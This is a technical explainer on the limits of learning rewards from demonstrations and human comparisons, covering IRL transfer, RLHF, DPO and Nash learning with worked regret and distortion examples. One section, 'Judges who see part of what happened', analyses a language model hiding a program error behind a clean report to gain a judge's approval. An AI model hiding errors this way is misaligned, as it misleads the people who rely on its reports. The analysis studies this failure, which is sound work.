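If rewards have a known range, copying an optimal expert still has low regret after a small change in the environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 over H steps, and each action leads to the same state as before except with probability at most η. If we run one policy in both environments with the same random draws, the runs first separate at step h with probability at most η, and their total rewards then differ by at most H − h + 1. Summing over steps, a policy's return changes by at most ηH(H + 1)/2. The expert's return may fall by this much and the best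 achievable return may rise by as much, so the regret is at most ηH(H + 1). For ten steps and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.11, compared with a maximum possible return of 10.

A theorem by Skalse and Abate may seem to contradict this. Suppose rewards can depend on the next state, and the new environment's transition probabilities differ from those of the original environment, even in a single state. They prove that some reward functions consistent with the demonstrations then rank policies in the new environment as differently as possible. This holds for both optimal and noisily rational experts, even if the assumed model of the expert is exactly right.

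The two results are compatible because the ranking of two options can reverse even when they differ very little in reward. Suppose going left leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the rooms are worth 1 and −1. Going right is worth −0.01, so an optimal expert goes left. If the chance of reaching the bad room rises to 51 per cent, going left is worth −0.02 on average. Going right is now better, but a robot that still goes left loses only 0.01.

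A robot that plans with an inferred reward instead of copying the expert can adapt to larger changes but may also make larger mistakes. The parcel robot's shaped reward gives −4 for taking the left corridor and 5 for leaving room X. If the builders' changes send it to room Y on only a fraction q of its trips down that corridor, going left is worth −4 + 5(1 − q) = 1 − 5q under the shaped reward, while going right is worth 0. The robot still goes left, which is also the best choice under the original reward, if q is below 0.2. If the potential at room X were −50 instead of −5, the limit on q would be 0.02.

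*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward learned from one expert still transfers after local changes in the transition probabilities. It also proves that the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities when the data come from at least two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) also proves guarantees for a new environment that is similar enough to the old one.

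In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the algorithm choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. They bound the number of demonstrations needed for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. None of these results helps in the closed-exit example, where the change is large and the only data come from an optimal expert who never took B or C.

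### States missing from the demonstrations

An algorithm may also have too few demonstrations to copy the expert in every state. Missing data does no harm in states the expert never enters, since a perfect copy never enters them either. The difficulty comes from states the expert rarely enters, which may be missing from the data by chance.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, determine how much return an imitator loses relative to the expert when the expert's policy is deterministic and may change from step to step. Given N demonstrations of H steps each in an environment with |S| states, an algorithm that copies the expert's action wherever the demonstrations show it falls short of the expert's return by at most a constant times |S|H²/N on average. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case if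 it does not know the transition probabilities.

The lower bound uses a task with one common state and many rare states, each of which occurs with probability 1/(N + 1) at any step. In every state, the expert's action earns reward and leads to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the run. At a given step, a given rare state is missing from all N demonstrations with probability about 0.37, and the algorithm then has to guess. If there are two actions, swapping their labels in a missing state doesn't change the data, so this is the original two-action case again.

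Suppose there are 100 rare states, two actions and 9,999 demonstrations, and each correct step earns 1. An algorithm that guesses makes a mistake with probability about 0.0018 per step. It loses about 0.10 in reward over ten steps and 0.39 over twenty. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss, because there are more chances for a mistake and each mistake loses more future reward.

Letting the algorithm question the expert while it acts does not improve the worst-case rate, because after a mistake it is stuck in the dead end, where the expert's answers are no use. Knowing the transition probabilities does help. Rajaraman and colleagues split the demonstrations in half. They copy the expert in the states that appear in the first half, and use the second half to match the expert's visit frequencies on runs that reach other states. This reduces the shortfall to at most a constant times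 |S|H^(3/2)/N. Their lower bound for this case is smaller by a factor of √H.

Lazzati and colleagues later proved that accurately estimating the whole consistent set can take a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They avoided this by estimating only a given reward function's shortfall, the measure of fit used in the muffin example. For linear rewards, the algorithm can estimate the expert's return from feature totals, so the number of demonstrations need not grow with the number of states.

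Zhao and colleagues show how to plan safely with an incomplete estimate of the reward. If the estimate never exceeds the true reward and understates an optimal expert's return by at most ε, then the policy that is best under the estimate has a regret of at most ε. This is because the policy's true return is at least its estimated return, which is at least the expert's estimated return, which is within ε of the optimum. If the estimate could exceed the true reward, a single overestimate could lead the robot to a state where it earns nothing.

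### Experts who fall short by a known amount

If the expert's return is known to be within t of the best, copying the expert guarantees a regret of at most t in the same environment. Sometimes no algorithm can do better. Suppose all three exits are open, the expert takes A, and t = 0.1. The consistent set includes the reward functions (0.9, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 1). Averaged equally over these two, A is worth 0.9 and the other exits 0.5 each, but the best exit is worth 1 under both. The minimax regret is therefore at least 0.1, which copying the expert achieves.

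With only exits A and B, an algorithm can do slightly better than copying by occasionally taking B, which lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.091, as in the earlier three-action example. Adding exit C removes this gain, because the algorithm does not know which of B and C might be better than A.

An algorithm can know that the expert is suboptimal and still be unable to guarantee an improvement. Suppose the data rule out every reward function except (0.9, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 1). The expert loses 0.1 by taking A under both, but A is still the best choice under their mean, so no algorithm can guarantee more than the expert's 0.9. To guarantee more, the algorithm needs to know which of the other exits is worth 1.

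When the environment changes slightly, the allowance t also adds to the loss, so copying has a regret of at most t + ηH(H + 1). When A closes, however, the minimax regret is 1/2 whether t is 0 or 0.1, because the demonstrations do not rank B and C in either case.

### When the data settle the reward but computation cannot

All the limits so far apply even to algorithms with unlimited computing time. In the post *IRL is hard*, Kosoy describes a task whose reward depends on a single unknown bit, which an observer cannot learn in a reasonable time, assuming that public-key encryption is secure. In each episode, the teacher chooses random messages and encrypts them. The environment decrypts them and uses them to set a puzzle, which she can solve because she knows the messages. Her behaviour depends on the bit, but everything looks random to an observer who has neither the messages nor the private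 keys. No observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the keys, can do significantly better than one who ignores the teacher.

One commenter objected that nobody learning ordinary human preferences faces an environment designed to hide them, and that people often solve problems in practice that are hard in theory. Kosoy replied that if cryptography is possible at all, computationally hard problems are not limited to a few specially designed cases. As a remedy, Kosoy suggested letting the learner and the teacher swap control without the environment knowing who is acting.

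This obstacle differs from indistinguishability because the two possible rewards produce different data. An observer with enough computing time could break the encryption and learn the bit, so the averaging argument does not apply. When the exit is closed, even unlimited computing time would not help, because the demonstrations contain no information about whether B is better than C.

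## Comparisons that omit strength or omit cases

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either, so developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the model to score well on it. Even when one judge with stable preferences makes all the comparisons, the data can omit how much better the preferred answer is and how good the answers are that nobody compared.

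### Two repairs and time for one

Suppose a developer can repair a language model's answer to only one of two equally common prompts. One repair is worth 1 and the other is worth d < 1. The judge prefers the repaired answer on both prompts, so the labels are the same whichever repair is worth 1. Averaged over the two possibilities, each repair is worth (1 + d)/2, so no algorithm can guarantee more than that, and choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees exactly that. With d = 0.1, the best guarantee is 0.55 and the minimax regret is 0.45.

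Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove the general result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* for labels that record only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. No algorithm that uses only such labels can select the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models (Theorem 4.1). Their proof also uses two prompts and two models, with each model better on a different prompt. Two possible preferences agree about every pair of answers but weigh the prompts differently, so they produce identical data. Whichever model the algorithm selects is therefore wrong under one of these preferences.

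The theorem does not limit how small the loss can be. If d is 0.99, choosing the wrong repair loses only 0.01. But the loss can be large. In an example by Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another improves the style of two answers, worth 0.2 each. An algorithm that counts wins selects the second model by two prompts to one.

If the developer could make both repairs, the labels would be sufficient, because giving the preferred answer to every prompt is optimal however the prompts are weighted. True reward is therefore lost only when the model must give a worse answer to one prompt to improve its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that fits a language model to the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. The average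 DPO loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell during training, but the loss on 27 of them rose. This suggests that trade-offs are common, though a higher DPO loss on a comparison does not always mean a worse answer.

Asking the judge one more question, which of the two repairs they prefer, would settle the example. This comparison still uses no numbers, but it is between models instead of answers to one prompt, so the theorem does not rule it out. Such questions are easy when two models differ on two or three prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two complete language models.

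### When one way of answering serves many queries

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how far from optimal a model trained only on comparisons can be. They treat a language model as a collection of m fixed ways of answering, which they call circuits. Post-training changes only which circuit answers which query. The algorithm knows the exact ranking of all m circuits for every query. Even so, for any model and any training algorithm, there is a utility function under which the best available model achieves at least c√m times the utility of the trained one, where c is a constant.

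A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 circuits and cannot tell queries apart, so it must use the same circuit, or the same random mixture of circuits, for all of them. The queries fall into k equal groups, and circuit i ranks first on the queries in group i. These rankings are consistent with k different reward functions. Under the i-th, circuit i has reward 1 on the queries in group i, and the other circuits have reward 0 there. On all other queries, every circuit has reward 0.01, apart from tiny differences that preserve the ranking.

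With ten groups, always using circuit i earns 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0.01 = 0.109 under the i-th function. No mixture of circuits averages more than 1/100 + 0.009 = 0.019 over the ten functions, because the probabilities of using the ten circuits add up to at most 1. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of groups.

| Groups | Best circuit earns | Guaranteed reward is at most | Worst-case regret is at least | Ratio is at least |
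|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.019 | 0.09 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 2.9 |

Ten groups (the square root of 100) give the largest ratio of the three, but two groups give the largest regret. A reader who sees only the ratio may overestimate the harm, because even the best circuit earns little with ten groups. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, the ratio rises to about 51, but the regret is only 0.01.

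Real models can tell queries apart to some extent, so the full proof divides the queries into groups that none of the model's ways of sorting them can separate well. Such a division exists when there are many more queries than circuits and internal categories and the model has a limited number of ways to sort the queries. If the model could send each query to its own best circuit, the rankings would be enough.

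Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons undervalue strategies that do fairly well everywhere but rarely come first. To put numbers on their example, suppose a direct style of answering is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three queries, a careful style is worth 0.9 on each, and a third style is worth 0, 0 and 1. The careful style has the highest total, 2.7, but never ranks first. The direct style beats it on two of the three queries, and an algorithm that scores the styles by their rankings picks the direct one. The rankings would be the same if the careful style were worth only 0.1 on each query, for a total of 0.3. If both cases are possible, the direct style can fall short of the best total by 0.7 and the careful style by 1.7, so the direct style is the safer of the two.

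They also tested whether a judge disfavours backtracking, in which a model stops to question its earlier steps. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they gave the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked it to choose between them. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, which is reasonable when both answers are correct. Backtracking helps on other questions, where the direct answer would have been wrong, and a preference label does not record how much worse a wrong answer is than a slow one.

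### Can choice frequencies supply the strength?

If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level, the strength of each preference can be calculated from how often the judge makes each choice. In the two-repair example with d = 0.1, the judge would choose the valuable repair 73 per cent of the time on its prompt and the other repair 52.5 per cent of the time on its own. About thirty labels on each prompt would identify the better repair with 95 per cent probability.

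Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets usually contain only one label for each pair, which is not enough to measure how often one option is preferred to the other. A reward model can estimate that frequency by pooling labels from similar pairs, which weakens the objection, but the estimate then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

Their other objection, that people can choose consistently even when the difference is trivial, is harder to answer. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in a second pair, one answer gives correct medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. A judge would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs because both choices are easy, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important.

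The form of the noise also affects what the data leave open. The usual Bradley-Terry model leaves open only the additive constant for each prompt, discussed earlier. Zhao and colleagues consider a version with linear scores, in which a judge picks an answer worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v). The judge picks the better answer 67 per cent of the time whether the two are worth 1 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.05. The frequencies therefore leave open a separate positive multiplier for each prompt, so they don't show which prompts matter most.

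For this version, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ratio that grows in proportion to m instead of √m. Suppose again that the model cannot tell queries apart, and that each of m groups strongly favours its own circuit. The multipliers could make one group important and the rest negligible. An algorithm that does not know which group matters picks the right circuit with probability at most 1/m in the worst case. The bound is higher than the one for noiseless rankings because the utilities on each query no longer have to add up to 1.

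Even when the usual model is correct, large differences in value are hard to measure. An answer that wins 99.9 per cent of comparisons is worth 6.9 more than its rival, and one that wins 99.99 per cent is worth 9.2 more. Telling these apart takes thousands of labels, because the rival wins only one comparison in a thousand or one in ten thousand. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that, under the known guarantees, algorithms that use only rankings need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range R of the rewards. They analyse a method that also uses numerical gaps between answers. If the errors in those gaps are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with variance V, the number of labels grows with R² + V instead of e^R·R². For R = 10 and small V, this reduces the number by a factor of about 22,000.

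This comparison is between two upper bounds on the loss, so it does not prove that rankings need so many labels. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential growth is unavoidable when all the data are collected in advance. If the conjecture is true, the obstacle would be a shortage of data, unlike in the noiseless two-repair example.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

The direct remedy is to ask labellers how much better one answer is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum asked them for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Dollar amounts are comparable across prompts, so one improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each. They prove that enough such data always identify the most preferred feasible model if utility rises in proportion to money and the stated amounts are accurate.

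Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The five labellers reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Nobody paid anything, and for some of the data the labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. In a small separate test, labellers who judged the same examples agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

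Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts contained a usable signal by training one model on them and another on plain comparisons with DPO, then using each to predict amounts it had not seen. The model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower. The amounts are therefore predictable and not just noise, but the result does not show that they measure importance correctly, because only that model was trained on the quantity being tested.

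A smaller experiment tests importance more directly. Labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum checked whether each training method favoured the model the labeller preferred. Training on amounts did so in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92 per cent of the time, and DPO 33 per cent.

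The results from ordinary training are less clear. The table compares the two methods on real labels. Its first four rows give the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model favoured the preferred answer, and the last row gives its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
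| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if the amounts shifted effort from style to substance. However, the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for them. Both models also lose to GPT-4 almost every time.

Asking for a value on every pair may be unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding some numerical ratings to complete rankings keeps the ratio below a constant, however many options there are. The number of ratings needed grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. In experiments by Viano and colleagues, a method that used rating gaps for only half of the training data did better than DPO.

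### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When the judge compares fragments of a longer task, the labels also depend on the criterion the judge uses. Most methods assume that the judge prefers the fragment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the judge instead prefers the fragment with less regret, meaning less expected return lost by taking the fragment's actions instead of the best ones.

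In one example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize and losing 10. A noiseless judge comparing total rewards prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The risky action is worth −0.5 on average with the smaller prize and 0.5 with the larger, so the judge's labels do not show which action is better. Taking the risky action half the time achieves the minimax regret for these two possible prizes, 0.25. A noisy Bradley-Terry judge's choices would reveal the prize in principle, but the judge would choose the win over the safe outcome 99.988 per cent of the time if the prize were 9 and 99.998 per cent if it were 11.

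By contrast, a judge who looks at regret prefers taking the risk to playing safe when the prize is 11, even if the gamble loses, because taking the risk is the right decision and has no regret. If the prize is 9, this judge prefers playing safe even to a gamble that wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. A fragment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked fragments show which actions are optimal in each state.

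The difference can be large when a task may end early. Suppose a robot can leave a building in one step or wander for ten, and its reward is either −1 on every step or +1 on every step. If the judge compares only fragments of equal length, by total reward, every comparison is a tie under both reward functions. The functions are a reversed pair, and the best and worst returns under each differ by 9, so every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 4.5. A judge who compares fragments by regret prefers steps towards the exit if the reward is −1 and steps away from it if the reward is +1.

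This advantage requires the judge to know already which decisions are good. In the gambling example, the judge must know the odds and the prize, and the labels then convey the judge's conclusion. The advantage disappears when a judge compares two single answers to the same prompt, because their difference in regret equals their difference in value. It therefore does not help with the two repairs.

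In a delivery game that Knox and colleagues designed, the regret model predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and it tended to produce better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to make people's choices fit an assumed model more closely. Showing people each fragment's total reward or regret worked well for both models, but it requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to follow one of the models also worked well, but in a follow-up with a new task it had no effect for one model. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. Where these methods work, they make an assumption about the judge more credible without changing what the judge values.

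### Answers nobody compared

Suppose every answer to a prompt is worth between 0 and 1, and a judge has compared answers A and B so often that we know A is worth 0.2 more. Nobody has compared a third answer, C, with either. C might be worth 1 and A 0.2, or C might be worth 0 and A 1. Giving C with probability 4/9 and A otherwise has a regret of about 0.44 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. With 90 uncompared answers instead of one, the minimax regret rises to 0.8, which always giving A achieves, because any one of the 90 might be excellent but the algorithm has little chance of finding it.

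A policy's coverage is the extent to which the data include the answers it would give. Viano and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, which is the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability in the data, averaged over the answers the policy gives. If a policy always gives the same answer, and that answer makes up 1% of those in the data, the coefficient is 100. If the data never include that answer, the coefficient is infinite. In their guarantees, the bound on the loss grows with the square root of the coefficient, so the bound is ten times as large when the coefficient is 100 as when it is 1, and there is no guarantee when the coefficient is infinite.

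An assumption about how rewards generalise can make up for some missing comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, a judge need not compare every pair of answers, because a few informative comparisons determine both weights. But if both answers in every pair have the same length, the weight on length remains unknown, however many pairs there are, and an algorithm that lengthens its answers could raise or lower the true reward. Under this assumption, the comparisons therefore need to vary in every feature that the policy might change.

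Rarely compared answers cause a different problem, because a lucky win can make a bad answer look good. Suppose answer A beats B in 75 per cent of a thousand comparisons. Each of 100 other answers is compared with B only once and has a 10 per cent chance of winning. About ten of them will win, and a method that chooses the reward function that best fits the data will rank those ten above A because they have never lost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each has a true reward 3.3 lower than A's.

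A pessimistic method avoids this by valuing each answer near the bottom of the range the data allow. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the first bounds on how much comparison data RLHF needs. They showed that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward function can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition. Viano and colleagues report a similar benefit. Their basic guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy under consideration, but when they add a penalty for departing from the data and draw the data from the starting model, it depends only on the coverage of the best policy. Pessimism cannot recover the value of an excellent answer that nobody compared, and the regret is still 0.8 in the example with 90 such answers.

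### How much reward more comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues bound the average gain that any algorithm can obtain from M comparisons. In their model, the reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The policy may depart from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, but only by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most K. Its average gain over the starting policy is then at most

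σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part that depends on M follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared, so the expected reward of each of those is still the overall mean. The policy can therefore beat that mean by no more than the best suitable compared answer does on average, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln n) on average.

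The bound grows very slowly. With p = 0.01 and K large enough not to matter, it is 4.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ for 3 million. Repeating comparisons between the same answers does not raise the bound, because it depends on the number of different answers. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that achieve a constant fraction of the bound, so the slow growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

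The bound is an average over normally distributed rewards, not a worst case, and it assumes the rewards are independent. With real reward models, comparing two answers also gives information about other answers, so the counting argument does not limit the gain in the same way.

Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted growth using a large reward model as the true reward and three smaller models trained on its comparisons. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward reached by the smallest model closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992. A linear function of ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers also chose how hard to optimise by looking at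 the true reward, which a developer could not do.

### Judges who see part of what happened

A comparison can also omit a case when the judge cannot tell two outcomes apart. Suppose a language model writes a program and reports the result. The judge sees either a clean report or a visible error. A clean report can mean that the program worked or that the model hid an error, and the judge believes that the program worked in 90 per cent of the cases with a clean report.

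Take a visible error as worth 0, a working program as worth x and a hidden error as worth y, with both x and y between −1 and 1. If the judge rates a clean report by what it is worth on average, and chooses it over a visible error 69 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if x = 1 and y = −1, which makes hiding an error as bad as possible, and also if x = 0.78 and y = 1, which makes hiding an error better than a working program. More labels on the same reports only confirm the equation. Giving the algorithm the judge's exact beliefs doesn't help either, since the equation already uses them.

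Now suppose the model faces a task it cannot do, so it must either show the error or hide it. Hiding the error with probability 1/2 has a regret of 1/2 whether y is 1 or −1, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. An algorithm that treats the judge's rating as the value of what actually happened assigns a hidden error a value of 0.8, the same as a working program. It therefore always hides the error, which has a regret of 1 if y is −1.

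The judge in this example applies the preferences correctly, and the 90 per cent belief may even be correct for the reports in the data. The problem is that no label compares a hidden error with a visible one. Assuming that a hidden error is never better than a visible one would be enough to choose correctly, because showing the error would then have no regret. Without that assumption, the judge could inspect the program's log in some comparisons, which would provide labels that depend on y alone.

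## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function to all the answers. When people want different things, the true reward has to combine their preferences somehow. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define the true reward as average utility across the population and ask how much of it a method can guarantee from pooled comparisons.

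In this model, each person assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to every possible answer to a prompt. A person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, applied to each person separately. The parameter b is the same for everyone. It is the reciprocal of the noise level β in earlier sections, so choices are less noisy when b is larger. Each person answers one comparison, but the number of people is unlimited. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations.

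A single judge's choice frequencies show how strongly that judge prefers one option to another, but pooling comparisons from different judges removes this information. Suppose b = 5 and people prefer x to y in 60 per cent of comparisons. If everyone has the same utilities, x is worth 0.08 more than y. But if about 60 per cent of people value x at 1 and y at 0, and the rest value them the other way round, x is worth 0.20 more on average.

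### A population in which every comparison is a tie

Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound with a population that has m options and two groups of people.

1. A minority, whose share of the population is q, values option A at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other option at a small amount ε.
2. Choose q so that q(σ(b) − 1/2) = (1 − q)(σ(bε) − 1/2). The left side is how much the minority raises A's win rate above 1/2, and the right side is how much everyone else lowers it. A therefore ties with every other option.
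3. Nobody has a preference between two options other than A, so those comparisons are ties as well. Every answer in the data is a fair coin toss.
4. Any of the m options could play the part of A without changing the data. As with one good action among many, every method picks A with probability at most 1/m in at least one of these relabelled populations.
5. A's average utility is q, and that of every other option is (1 − q)ε. By step 2, the ratio between them is (σ(bε) − 1/2)/(ε(σ(b) − 1/2)). As ε shrinks, this approaches (b/4)/(σ(b) − 1/2), which equals

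(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

With b = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority is about 2.5 per cent of the population. These people choose A over another option 99.3 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 48.75 per cent of the time, so A is chosen 50 per cent of the time overall. A's average utility is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of each other option. The distortion is lower when there are few options, because a random choice is then more likely to pick A. It is at least 1.43 with two options, 2.20 with ten and 2.50 with a hundred.

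The table gives the limit for three values of b when there are many options. The last column gives the largest regret that the same kind of population can force.

| b | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion is at least | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 0.32 |

The two limits come from different populations. In the population with ε = 0.01, choosing another option instead of A loses only 0.015, although the ratio is 2.53. The regret of 0.21 comes from setting ε to 0.35, which makes the minority 42 per cent of the population. A is then worth 0.42 on average and the other options 0.20, a ratio of about 2.

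The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. With b = 5, a small difference in utility changes the probability of a choice by 1.25 per unit, but a difference of 1 changes it by only 0.493, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The minority's strong preference therefore counts for less than it should, by a factor of 1.25/0.493, or 2.53. If the probability rose in proportion to the difference in utility, a method could calculate the average difference exactly from pooled win rates and find A.

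Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the limit still applies even if the method chooses each pair based on earlier answers, provided each person answers only once.

Missing A matters only if one accepts average utility as the goal. In the example with ε = 0.01, choosing A gives 97.5 per cent of people nothing, although each loses only 0.01. Averaging also requires assuming that a utility of 1 is worth the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

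### A method that attains the limit

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, instead of fitting a reward function. It uses these win rates to define a game in which two players each choose a policy and a random person picks the better of two answers, one drawn from each policy. The method outputs an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 per cent of comparisons, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, the method is the voting rule known as maximal lotteries.

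The proof that this method attains the limit needs one inequality. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. Then

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ (b/4)·U(x) − (σ(b) − 1/2)·U(y).

The proof starts with one person with utilities u. If u(x) is at least u(y), the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the person's chance of choosing x, minus 1/2, is at most (b/4)(u(x) − u(y)). Since σ(b) − 1/2 is at most b/4, using it as the coefficient of u(y) cannot lower this bound. If u(x) is less than u(y), the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at −b and 0, so the same difference is at most (σ(b) − 1/2)(u(x) − u(y)). Replacing the coefficient of u(x) with b/4 cannot lower this bound either. Both cases now have the same bound, and averaging it over people gives the inequality.

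Now let π be the policy that Nash learning outputs and π* the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Because π is an equilibrium strategy, it wins at least half of its comparisons with π*. The inequality therefore gives

0 ≤ (b/4)·U(π) − (σ(b) − 1/2)·U(π*),

so U(π*)/U(π) is at most (b/4)/(σ(b) − 1/2), exactly the lower bound from the tied population. With b = 5, the policy achieves at least 39 per cent of the best possible average utility.

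The method can be run without knowing b. The proof also holds when the policy is constrained to stay close to the starting model, as long as mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed. Gölz and colleagues consider a person who, when comparing the best answer with the worst, picks the worst 1 per cent of the time. This corresponds to b = 4.6 and a distortion of at most 2.34, which they call a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

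### What a single reward function rewards

Standard RLHF fits one Bradley-Terry reward to each answer, as though all the comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues credit *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) with the observation that these rewards rank answers by their Borda count, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, an answer's predicted share of wins rises with its fitted reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

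An answer's share of wins depends on which answers it was compared with. The table shows a population with b = 5, adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof that RLHF has higher distortion than Nash learning.

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.0098 |

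A ties with B, C beats B in 50.01 per cent of comparisons, and A beats C in 50.9 per cent. But if 99 per cent of the draws used to form pairs are B, A and C are seldom compared, and C has the highest share of wins. With unlimited data and no constraint, RLHF then always outputs C, although A is worth more than three times as much.

The next table compares the distortion of the two methods without a constraint. The upper limit for RLHF at b = 1 comes from Gölz and colleagues. The best limits at b = 5 and b = 10 come from *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026), which proves that Borda's distortion is at most twice that of Nash learning.

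| b | Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

For large b, RLHF's distortion is close to b and Nash learning's is close to b/2. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. It maximises the same likelihood as RLHF, but with an answer's reward expressed in terms of how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model.

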